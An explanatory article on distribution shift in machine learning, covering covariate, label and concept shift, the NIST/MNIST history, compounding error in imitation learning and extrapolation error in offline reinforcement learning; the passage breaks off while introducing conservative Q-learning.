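# Distribution shift and the failure of deployed machine-learning models

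## What does the i.i.d. assumption promise, and in what ways can it fail?

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to examples, that turns an input into a prediction, such as a set of blood values into a diagnosis. Developers fit the rule to one set of examples, the training data, and then apply it to new inputs that come without correct answers. The standard justification is the assumption that all the examples, old and new, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed probability distribution. In practice, the distribution that produced the training data (the training distribution) often differs from the one that produces the data the model is used on (the deployment distribution), and any such difference is called a distribution shift.

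The i.i.d. assumption usually fails for ordinary reasons. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) lists biased collection of the training sample, an environment that changes over time or from place to place, a change in how instruments record the input, and new categories that were absent from the training data. How much damage follows depends on which part of the assumption fails.

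### Risk and the held-out estimate

Write p(x, y) for the probability that the training distribution gives to an input x together with its correct label y. Let f be the model and L(f(x), y) the loss, a number for how bad the prediction f(x) is when the truth is y. The risk of the model is its expected loss:

risk under p = Σ p(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

The sum runs over all possible pairs, and an integral replaces it where inputs are continuous. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the long-run error rate. Developers can't compute the risk directly because they don't know p, but they can compute the average loss over n actual examples, which is called the empirical risk.

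This average is too low on the training examples because the fitting procedure chose f to make it small. Developers therefore hold some examples back. The expected loss on each held-out example equals the risk, so their average loss, the held-out error, is an unbiased estimate of the error on any later example from p. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) states that the estimate holds for deployment only as long as the new samples come from the same distribution.

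That argument used identical distribution and nothing else. Independence enters with the error bar. When the n losses are independent their variances add, and the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, use the textbook interval for an observed error rate ν,

ν ± z · √(ν(1 − ν)/n)

with z close to 2 for 95% confidence. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 test examples becomes 1% ± 0.2%, or 100 mistakes give or take 20.

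The two halves of the assumption can fail separately, with different symptoms. If the examples come from the right distribution but depend on one another, the estimate is still correct on average, but the interval around it is too narrow. MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits and a standard benchmark since the 1990s, has this defect. Yadav and Bottou traced its images back to the people who wrote them and found that 4,999 of the 10,000 test images came from only 48 writers, about 104 images each. If mistakes on digits by the same writer had a correlation of just 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the variance of the average error over those images would grow by a factor of 1 + 103 × 0.01, or roughly 2, as if half of the images were missing. Yadav and Bottou expect little practical harm, because these images are very clean and contribute few of the errors. They do recommend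 shuffling the training images, which also come in long runs by one writer.

Exchangeability, a weaker property than i.i.d., means that the joint probability of a sequence of examples is the same whatever their order. Exchangeability is enough to justify splitting data at random and expecting the held-out part to resemble the rest.

Another condition is that nobody has used the held-out examples to choose the model. The makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them, providing a nearly untouched test set after twenty-five years of experiments on the public one. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, made errors on 0.82% (± 0.2) of the public test images and 1.08% (± 0.1) of the recovered ones. The two intervals overlap slightly, so this network alone gives only weak evidence that repeated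 use of the public test set had made its error rates too optimistic, but most of the other methods Yadav and Bottou tried also had higher error rates on the recovered images. The ranking of methods changed much less than their absolute error rates. A model can therefore have a higher error rate than expected on new data even when the distribution has hardly shifted.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

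Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y|x) is how likely each label is given the input, p(y) is how often each label occurs, and p(x|y) is how likely each input is given the label. The main kinds of shift correspond to a change in one factor of a pair, either p(x) and p(y|x) or p(y) and p(x|y), while the other factor stays the same.

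In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), p(x), changes but p(y|x) does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images of dogs in front of grass that then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". A model that had learned p(y|x) exactly for every possible input would still give the best possible answers after this change. Real models only approximate p(y|x), and they do so best where training examples were plentiful. They may also have learned a shortcut, such as treating grass as a sign of a dog, that worked on the training images but stops working elsewhere.

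In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. For example, a disease looks the same in a specialist clinic and in a screening programme for the general public, but it is far more common in the clinic, and this difference has large consequences. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of people who have the disease and clears 90% of people who do not. Among 1,000 clinic patients, half of whom are ill, it flags 450 of the 500 ill people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. The probability that a flagged patient is ill, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is therefore 450/500, or 90%.

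In a population where a tenth of people are ill, the same test flags 90 of the 100 ill and 90 of the 900 healthy among 1,000 people, so its positive predictive value drops to 50%. The test and the disease are unchanged, and the error rate is still 10% because the test is wrong for 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Someone who monitored only accuracy would therefore miss that half of all the alarms were false. If the test had 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity instead, the same change in population would raise the error rate from 12.5% to 18.5%.

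Concept shift is a change in the relation between label and input. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past use, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. If many households put panels on their roofs, a hot afternoon that used to mean heavy demand on the grid may come to mean much less. The same input now has a different correct answer, and no amount of extra data from before the panels would reveal it. (When such a change happens over time, many people call it concept drift.)

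These definitions overlap. In the medical example p(y|x) changed too, since a positive result meant a 90% chance of illness in the clinic and a 50% chance outside it. Tamang and colleagues define "semantic shift" as any change in p(y|x), which, taken literally, would include the medical example. It seems more useful to keep "concept shift" for changes that a new mix of labels cannot explain, because the two kinds of change need different repairs. A doctor who knows the new prevalence can correct the predictive value with arithmetic, but the electricity company needs new data.

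### Changing groups and missing inputs

Two further terms overlap with these. Data often consist of groups, such as hospitals, dialects or age bands, and the overall risk is the average of the group risks, weighted by group size. Subpopulation shift is a change in the groups' proportions between training and deployment. It can raise the overall error even if the model does as well on every group as before, because a group on which it already did badly has grown.

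The other term is support, the set of inputs to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. Loss of support means that deployment contains inputs that training could never have produced. This differs in kind from ordinary covariate shift, where an input may be rare in training but more data from the same distribution will add to the little evidence about it. Such data cannot help with an input that had probability zero, so the model's output there depends on how its functional form extrapolates.

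These kinds of shift can occur together. Hotter summers change the electricity model's inputs in the same years that rooftop panels change how those inputs relate to the target. Tamang and colleagues also count the appearance of a new class as semantic shift, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox. This case combines a change in the labels, a change in the relation of label to image, and a loss of support. The classifier cannot answer correctly because "fox" is not among its outputs.

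### What reweighting can repair

If the shift affects only how often things occur, there is an exact correction. Write q for the deployment distribution. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

risk under q = Σ q(x, y) · L(f(x), y) = Σ p(x, y) · w(x, y) · L(f(x), y), where w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y)

The deployment risk is the training risk with each example's loss weighted by the ratio of its deployment density to its training density. A developer can estimate it by averaging the weighted losses over old labelled data, and can also train the model to minimize that average. The weight reduces to q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift, because the unchanged factor p(y|x) cancels, and to q(y)/p(y) under label shift.

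The medical example illustrates the identity. Half of the clinic patients were ill, compared with a tenth of the screened population, so each ill clinic patient gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each healthy one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After weighting, the 450 correct alarms and the 50 false alarms each count as 90, so the clinic data give the right predictive value of 50% without data from new patients.

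The correction uses data less efficiently because it weights examples unequally. A common measure of how much data effectively remains is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 1,000 clinic patients it is about 610. Larger shifts reduce it further. If some type of input made up 1% of training and makes up 20% of deployment, its weight is 20, and ten examples out of a thousand determine a fifth of the estimate.

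The method needs overlapping support because the ratio is undefined where p is zero and q is not. The weighted sum leaves those inputs out, and reweighting other examples cannot make up for their absence. If 5% of deployment inputs lie outside the training support, the true error rate could be anywhere within a band five percentage points wide, however large the training set.

It also needs an estimate of the ratio itself, and any error in the weights carries over into the estimated risk. How hard the ratio is to estimate depends on the kind of shift. For label shift, a good estimate of the new label frequencies is enough. For covariate shift, the developer needs a sample of deployment inputs, though not their labels. Even with that sample, estimating the ratio for images or text is a hard statistical problem, since almost no input occurs twice. For concept shift, the weight depends on q(y|x),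 which the developer can't learn without labelled examples from deployment. With enough of those, the developer can measure the error directly and has little need for the weights.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira named covariate shift in his 2000 paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He showed that when the model family cannot represent the true relation, weighting by the density ratio is the right choice in large samples. In moderate samples, raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1 can do better, because the milder weights reduce noise, though they add some bias. If the model family can represent the true relation, unweighted fitting is better.

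Other researchers had been describing similar problems under other names, and there have been several attempts to standardize the terms. A 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gathered much of the work under one heading. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tied the terms to the direction of causation. They kept covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, and prior probability shift, their name for label shift, for problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. The direction of causation gives a practical reason to expect one factor to stay stable while the other changes. The vocabulary has never quite settled, as the "semantic shift" of 2025 shows, so it helps to check which factor a given paper holds fixed.

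### The handwriting test that did not match its training set

MNIST's data come from an early and well-documented case of distribution shift. In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help find out whether machines could read handwritten census forms. NIST sent competing groups a training set of characters, then a test set, and the groups met in May 1992 to compare results. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that most participants found the test characters different from the training characters and harder to recognise. The training characters came from forms that 2,100 Census field workers had filled in and sent back to their employer, while the test characters came from forms that 500 high-school students had filled in during a class.

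NIST then ran a check that remains a good model for such cases. Its researchers took 500 writers from each set, trained one type of classifier on 450 writers from one set or the other, and tested it on batches of 50 writers from each, which gave these error rates on digits:

| Training writers | Error on Census workers | Error on students |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

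A developer who trained a classifier on some Census workers' digits and tested it on those of other Census workers would have expected an error of 1.7%, but the error on students' digits was four times as high. A classifier trained on students did about equally well on both groups. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the students' digits were more varied and roughly included the Census workers' digits. For example, students wrote the European seven, with a crossbar, far more often than Census workers did. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data and changed nothing else, its error on the test digits fell from 4.7% to 4.1%.

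This looks like covariate shift with thin support in places. Every form asked for each digit equally often, which leaves little room for label shift, and a person who classified 10,000 of the test digits got only 1.57% wrong, so the marks still meant the same digits. The reason the inputs differed is less certain. *The MNIST Database*, the page on which LeCun, Cortes and Burges later released MNIST, attributes the difference to the two populations of writers, but Wilkinson and colleagues called that hypothesis unproven. NIST had cut the characters out of the two sets of forms with different software. The older program, used on the Census workers' forms, produced 9% fewer isolated characters, mainly because it failed where characters touched or overlapped. If those characters were also harder to read, the training set was clean partly because the software had discarded difficult cases. The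 results for letters also give reason to doubt that the students just wrote less neatly, because each set was harder for a classifier trained on the other and neither was clearly more general.

LeCun, Cortes and Burges removed the mismatch, arguing that sensible conclusions from learning experiments require results that do not depend on how the samples are split between training and testing. They divided the students into two groups of 250, put one group in the training set and the other in the test set, and filled up each set with digits from Census workers. The public version has 30,000 training images and 5,000 test images from each population, and no writer appears in both sets. This was reasonable for a benchmark, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that MNIST was meant from the beginning for comparing methods. But error on the MNIST test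 set estimates error on new writers from an even mixture of Census workers and students. It does not show how well a model would read digits from a third population, and MNIST no longer tests what the Census Bureau originally wanted to know, which was how well a system trained on one set of people reads the handwriting of another.

In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) tested classifiers trained on MNIST on 10,000 real US ZIP codes, assembled from NIST digit images so that all five digits of a code were by the same writer. One of the classifiers, a support vector machine, misread 2.07% of single MNIST digits. If mistakes were independent and equally likely for every digit, it should misread at least one digit in 9.9% of the codes, but it did so in only 7.0%. Wagstaff suggests that label shift is part of the reason. Zeros, threes,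 fours and fives are the most common digits in ZIP codes, eights and nines are scarce, and classifiers do better on some digits than on others.

But two other things also changed. One person's mistakes tend to bunch together, so the same number of misread digits spoils fewer codes. The mix of writers also differs. According to the counts in Wagstaff and in Yadav and Bottou, students wrote half of the MNIST test images but make up only about one in seven of the writers from whom Wagstaff drew her codes, which is a subpopulation shift towards the neater group. Shift need not hurt, and all three changes would probably lower the error, but a single comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

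In each of these cases, the data changed because of something outside the model, whether a new population, another season or different software. A model whose predictions lead to actions can also cause the change itself, because those actions help determine which inputs it receives next.

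## Why does a policy learned from logged data go wrong once it acts?

Suppose a hospital has recorded every dose of insulin its doctors gave, with the patient's readings before and after. A developer might want to learn a rule for choosing doses from these records, without trying out half-trained versions on patients. In reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, the patient's readings are called the state s, and the dose is called the action a. The reward r is a number that scores what happens next, for example 1 for each hour in which the blood sugar stays in a safe range. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

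The records then form a log of transitions (s, a, r, s'), where s' is the next state. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed log like this, with no new trials. The behaviour policy is the rule that produced the logged decisions, here the doctors' practice, and the learned policy is the rule that training produces.

Both halves of the i.i.d. assumption fail in this setting. The samples aren't independent, because successive readings from one patient resemble each other and each depends on earlier doses. A million transitions from a thousand patients therefore carry much less information than a million independent draws would. The training and deployment states also have different distributions, because the learned policy acts differently from the behaviour policy that produced the data. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, contrasts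 this with ordinary supervised learning, since the training states come from running the behaviour policy, but the learned policy's performance depends on the states it reaches when it runs.

The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions under a policy π shows where the change enters:

p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

When the learned policy replaces the doctors, only the factors π change. The factors p(s'|s, a) stay the same, because a patient in a given state responds to a given dose as before. So this is covariate shift over pairs of state and action, and it need not involve concept shift. Support is lost wherever the learned policy gives a dose that no doctor gave to a patient in that state. A different dose now also leads to different readings later, so even small differences between the policies can add up over a long sequence.

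Some of this shift is also intended, since a policy can only improve on the doctors by doing something they did not do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial from 2020, treats the difference between the learned policy and the one that produced the log as the key challenge of the field. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) finds a clear difference in log-likelihood between logged state–action pairs and those an agent produced after training on the same log. The shift can be especially large when the agent is much better than the policy behind its log. One offline method, for example, could train an agent to run moderately well using transitions from a random policy. The shift is also worse when the log comes from a single policy, because the agent easily leaves the narrow range of situations in it.

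### How small mistakes compound

The simplest way to learn a policy from a log is to ignore the rewards and train an ordinary classifier to predict the logged action from the logged state. This method, behaviour cloning, is the basic form of imitation learning, and it makes sense when the log comes from an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that its performance can fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length.

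Suppose a task lasts T steps (the horizon) and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the learned policy disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits. Held-out error on the expert's log estimates ε.

Now imagine that both policies start from the same state. As long as they have agreed, they have visited the same states, so the probability that they first disagree at a particular step is at most the error probability for that step. Adding these up, the probability that they have parted by any given time is at most Tε. Once they have parted, the held-out error gives no information about the learned policy, which might pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε per step, and there are T steps. With J for the expected total cost,

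J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Take a task of 100 steps and a 1% chance of error at each. If the policy is just as accurate after a mistake as before it, it takes 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong step on average. If instead the first mistake leads to states where it is always wrong, it is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of wrong steps is

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

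Both policies would have a held-out error of 1% on the expert's log. On a ten-step task, the policy that recovers would take 0.1 wrong steps on average, and the one that does not would take about 0.53. Lengthening the task to 100 steps multiplies these mistakes by ten for the first policy and by about seventy for the second. The bound for the longer task is 100 wrong steps, which is useless as a prediction because no policy could take more.

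The square is not just an artefact of a crude proof, though. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it receives the correct previous item, and in use it receives its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes can then reach

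T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

which is about 29 for the same 100 steps and 1% error. This is the number that results if one mistake reverses all later answers until another mistake reverses them back. For small ε it grows in proportion to T²ε, and on very long sequences it levels off at half of all answers.

### Letting the expert correct the learned policy

If the expert's log lacks the states the learned policy gets into, an obvious repair is to collect them. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It begins with behaviour cloning on the expert's runs. The developer then lets the resulting policy act, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each. The developer adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In the early rounds the expert may share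 control, because a bad first policy can spend a lot of time in states that a better one would never reach.

The guarantee improves because ε now refers to states that the learned policy itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Consider a run in which the learned policy acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Giving the learned policy one more step changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. It takes T such changes to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learned policy alone, so

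J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The size of this improvement depends on u. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound is linear in T, as with the policy that made one mistake in 100 steps. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a modest constant. But if even the expert could not recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, the bound is quadratic again, and correction in training cannot teach the policy to recover either.

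The two error rates are also different quantities. A single classifier now has to copy the expert in all the states that successive policies reached. This may be harder than copying the expert only in the states the expert visits, so the classifier's ε may be larger.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A linear policy updated the steering five times a second from a small image of the screen. With behaviour cloning, training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. The kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes several policies at random. With DAgger, which used one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never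 fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its log therefore had no examples of Mario standing right next to one. The cloned policy sometimes got him there and then left him stuck, and more expert data did not help. DAgger added these states to the training set, labelled with the correct action, and the policy learned to get free. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300.

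The effect is much smaller when little of the input depends on past actions. On a set of about 6,600 handwritten words, a classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter always supplied during training, raised accuracy to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained the classifier on its own previous guesses, raised accuracy to 85.5%. A wrong guess can have only a limited effect on later ones because it doesn't change the image of the next letter.

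These are good results, but DAgger can't learn from logged data alone. It has to let an imperfect policy act to find unfamiliar states, and it needs an expert who can say what to do in them. Both are possible in a racing game, but the hospital developer wanted to avoid letting an imperfect policy act.

### When a longer task need not be much harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound makes learning from a fixed set of demonstrations look worse than it has to be. They do not dispute the inequality, but they argue that average error per step may be the wrong thing to measure when working out how much data it takes to get a good policy.

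Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the developer has 1,000 candidate policies, including the expert's. The developer picks one that agrees with the expert throughout 1,000 independent demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of all runs would pass this test with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than e^(−1000p). Even with 1,000 candidates, the chance that any with p above 1% passes is below 5%. This bound does not depend on the length of the demonstrations. If a departure loses at most 1 unit of reward at each of T steps, the expected loss is at most about 0.01T, which is linear in the horizon. If the total reward of a run is bounded, as when only success at the end counts, the expected loss need not grow with the horizon.

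The policy in the earlier example has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, so it departs from the expert in 63% of runs and would almost certainly have failed on some of the 1,000 demonstrations.

The result requires that the set of candidates contain the expert's policy and that the set's complexity not grow with the horizon, which usually means that one rule serves at every step. If the developer has to learn a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth can return. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. When the expert sometimes acts at random, the guarantees are more complicated and generally weaker. Foster, Block and Misra also show that, under the favourable conditions, online correction cannot do better in general without further assumptions about the candidates.

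This seems to fit the earlier experiments well enough. A linear rule that steers from a 25-by-19-pixel image can hardly reproduce everything a human driver does, so the racing game probably violates the first condition. A large network trained on many varied demonstrations may come closer to satisfying it. Compounding error is real, but a long task does not by itself prove it will be severe.

### Values for actions that nobody tried

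Imitation does not use the rewards, so it cannot distinguish the doctors' good decisions from their bad ones. Most other offline methods try to distinguish them by estimating a value function, Q(s, a). This is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. An agent that knew Q for the best possible policy could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

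Q-learning, a standard method, estimates this function from transitions. For each logged (s, a, r, s') it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s', a')

where the maximum runs over all actions a' that are possible in the next state. The reward r and the next state s' are in the log, but the action a' may not be. The target still needs a value for it, and the only one available is the model's own current estimate.

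Q-learning can produce wrong value estimates for actions that are missing from the log, an error that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Training uses these estimates as labels, so an error about an action that nobody tried spreads to the values of actions that the log does contain. An ordinary classifier can also be wrong about inputs outside its training data, but those errors do no harm until such an input arrives.

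Suppose the hospital log shows that doctors gave patients in a given condition between 2 and 10 units, and that higher doses within this range worked better. A model may continue the trend and assign an even higher value to 40 units. The doctors avoided that dose because it would have been dangerous, so the log contains no evidence of the danger.

Fujimoto and colleagues list two sources of error besides absent data. If the environment is partly random, a few logged outcomes of an action may not represent what usually follows it. Training also weights each pair of state and action by how often it occurs in the log, so the model may fit poorly on pairs that are rare in the log but common under the learned policy. Reweighting can help with this second problem, but not where the log lacks pairs that the learned policy favours.

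This kind of failure can happen even without a neural network and with a log of optimal behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues construct an environment with two states and two actions, where the only reward is 1, for taking action B in state 1. The log contains only the best possible behaviour, which is to take B in state 1 and then return from state 2 with action A. They apply an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over logged uses of that action, with more weight on uses in nearby states. Since the log has just one use of each action, the method gives each action the same value in both states. At γ = 0.99, it values B at about 50.3 and A at about 49.7. Both values are correct for the states where the log contains those actions. But because B has the higher value, the policy also chooses it in state 2, where it earns nothing.

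### Why the errors are upward, and how they grow

Because Q-learning takes the maximum over estimated values, it tends to pick out actions whose values it has overestimated, even when extrapolation errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose that ten actions have the same true value and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, each estimate is correct, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 1.5. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still describes the problem this way, saying that the search over all future actions produces gross overestimates and the policy then exploits value that does not exist.

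The overestimate also feeds on itself. Let m be the amount by which the maximum overshoots at each step, and suppose for simplicity that it is constant. After one update, the value of a logged pair is too high by γm. The next update uses a value that already contains this error and adds a new overshoot, which gives γm + γ²m. Continued indefinitely, the bias approaches

γm + γ²m + γ³m + … = γm/(1 − γ)

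At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, an overshoot of m per step adds about 63m to the estimated value after 100 rounds of updates and eventually 99m. If no reward is larger than 1, no true value can be larger than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an overshoot of 1 per step eventually adds almost as much as the best possible policy could earn.

Assuming a constant m may understate the problem, because the overshoot may grow as the model's values rise. If the overshoot is a fixed fraction c of the current value, each update multiplies the value by γ(1 + c) and then adds the reward. At γ = 0.99, this factor exceeds 1 when c is greater than 1/99, or about 1%, and the estimates then grow without limit.

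When an agent that learns online overestimates an action, it tends to try that action, receive a disappointing reward, and lower its estimate. The mistake can even be useful, since it makes the agent explore actions it knows little about. An agent trained on a fixed log can't try the action during training, so its estimate stays too high and isn't really tested until after deployment.

### Two agents, one log

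Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with simulated robots, mainly a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They repeated the experiments with a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions such as the forces on a joint. It trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with high estimated Q. In every setting, one DDPG agent acted and produced the log, and a second agent, starting from random weights, learned from the log without acting.

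| Setting | How the log arose | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent did during its training, with strong random noise (scale 0.5) added to its actions | 1 million |
| Concurrent | The actions of an agent that was training at the same time, with the usual noise (scale 0.1) | 1 million |
| Imitation | The actions of an agent that had finished training | 1 million |
| Imperfect demonstrations | The same expert, with 30% of its actions random and noise (scale 0.3) on the others | 100,000 |

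They ran each experiment with five random seeds, and every 5,000 steps they measured the average reward over ten noise-free episodes. To check the value estimates, they also started from 100 logged state–action pairs, ran the current policy to the end of the episode, and compared the actual return with its Q network's prediction.

In each of the first three settings, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that produced its log. The paper plots these scores as learning curves and doesn't give a table. On the hopping robot, the offline agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged in all three settings.

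The concurrent setting is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same transitions at the same time, so poor data or a weak method could not explain why the offline agent did worse. The main difference was that only the other agent chose the actions. If the acting agent overestimated an action's value, its next actions tested the estimate, and the results went into the shared log. The offline agent had different overestimates, which went untested. It performed much worse than the acting agent in every trial, while the acting agent's value estimates stayed stable. This is strong evidence that the failure came from the mismatch between the log and the learned policy rather than from general instability in the algorithm.

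The other two settings were also difficult. The final buffer was large and deliberately varied, but it is hard to cover the possible actions when they have several dimensions. The half-cheetah has six joints to control, and if each could take only ten levels of force, there would be a million combinations in a single state, as many as there were transitions in the whole log. In the imitation setting, the log contained only expert behaviour. The agent could have done well by copying it, but it soon drifted towards actions the expert never took, because it had no examples of how badly they turn out. Good demonstrations made this problem worse because they covered such a narrow range of behaviour.

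The failure goes away when the log covers the possible states and actions. Fujimoto and colleagues also collected 5,000 steps from a completely random policy on two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a point with a two-jointed arm. DDPG learned both tasks offline, even though the log contained no skilled behaviour.

### Restricting the policy to actions like those in the log

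Their remedy follows from this diagnosis. If the values of missing actions cannot be trusted, the agent should not consider those actions, either when it acts or when it computes its targets. For problems small enough to list every state and action, this takes one change to the target:

r + γ max Q(s', a'), over only those actions a' that the log contains for state s'

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that ordinary Q-learning on a fixed log finds the best policy for a fictitious environment. In that environment, any state-action pair missing from the log ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value estimate. Restricting Q-learning to logged pairs removes these false endings. They prove that if the real environment is deterministic, and every non-final state that the log leads to also has a logged action, the restricted method converges to the best policy that the log can support.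 From any state in the log, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

The policy may do better because it can combine pieces of different histories. For example, one doctor may have managed the first day of treatment well and another the second. If both had patients who passed through the same state in between, the policy can follow the first doctor and then the second. The guarantee does not fully hold when outcomes are random, because even a logged action may need very many repetitions before its average result is clear.

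With continuous states and actions, almost no pair occurs twice, so the policy has to be restricted to pairs similar to those in the log rather than to the logged pairs themselves. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model on the log to propose actions like those logged for a given state. It draws ten proposals, adjusts each within a narrow range using another network, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It also trains two Q networks and uses a weighted combination of their estimates as the training target, with a weight of 0.75 on the lower one. The two estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, so favoring the lower one discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

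BCQ falls between behaviour cloning and ordinary Q-learning, depending on the number of proposals and the width of the adjustment. It amounts to behaviour cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning, including its extrapolation error, if proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy in all four settings. Behaviour cloning did best on the expert's log but poorly on the imperfect demonstrations, where it copied the random actions along with the good ones. BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator there. Its value estimates also remained stable. When Fujimoto and colleagues allowed larger adjustments on the expert's log, performance fell and the estimates became less stable, as should happen if distance from the log is the cause.

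They also tried a more obvious alternative, training groups of four or ten Q networks and having the policy choose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. This steadied the value estimates but did not keep the policy close enough to the expert's actions, and it performed worse than BCQ. Disagreement between networks is evidently an imperfect guide to whether an action is in the data, since networks with the same design can make the same extrapolation errors.

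BCQ depends on its generative model, which may propose actions unlike those in the log. With slightly different settings, some runs of the concurrent experiment on the half-cheetah became unstable after 750,000 or more iterations, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspect this was the cause. Restricting the policy to actions like those in the log also limits how far it can improve. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up study, used logs from a single behaviour policy and found that the existing batch methods, as well as the standard ones, failed to outperform that policy. Such a log may show only one or two actions for any kind of state, so a method that stays close to it has very few to choose from. Later methods often lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions instead of ruling them out.

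## How well do cautious methods for offline reinforcement learning work?

An offline method has to improve on the logged decisions without relying on value estimates that the log doesn't support. Some methods keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. BCQ, for example, chooses only among actions like those in the log. Other methods don't restrict the policy's choices but lower the estimated value of unsupported actions, which makes the policy less likely to choose them.

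Both remedies have drawbacks. If every doctor in the hospital log gave too little insulin, a policy that stays close to their decisions will also give too little. Many such methods also need a model of the behaviour policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this model may be inaccurate when the log mixes several sources. Lowering value estimates does not require this model, but it also lowers the estimated value of good actions that nobody tried.

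### Conservative Q-learning, term by term

Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to the usual squared error of Q-learning. In the most common form of their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), training minimizes the average over the log of

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log)] + ½ · (Q(s, a_log) − target)²

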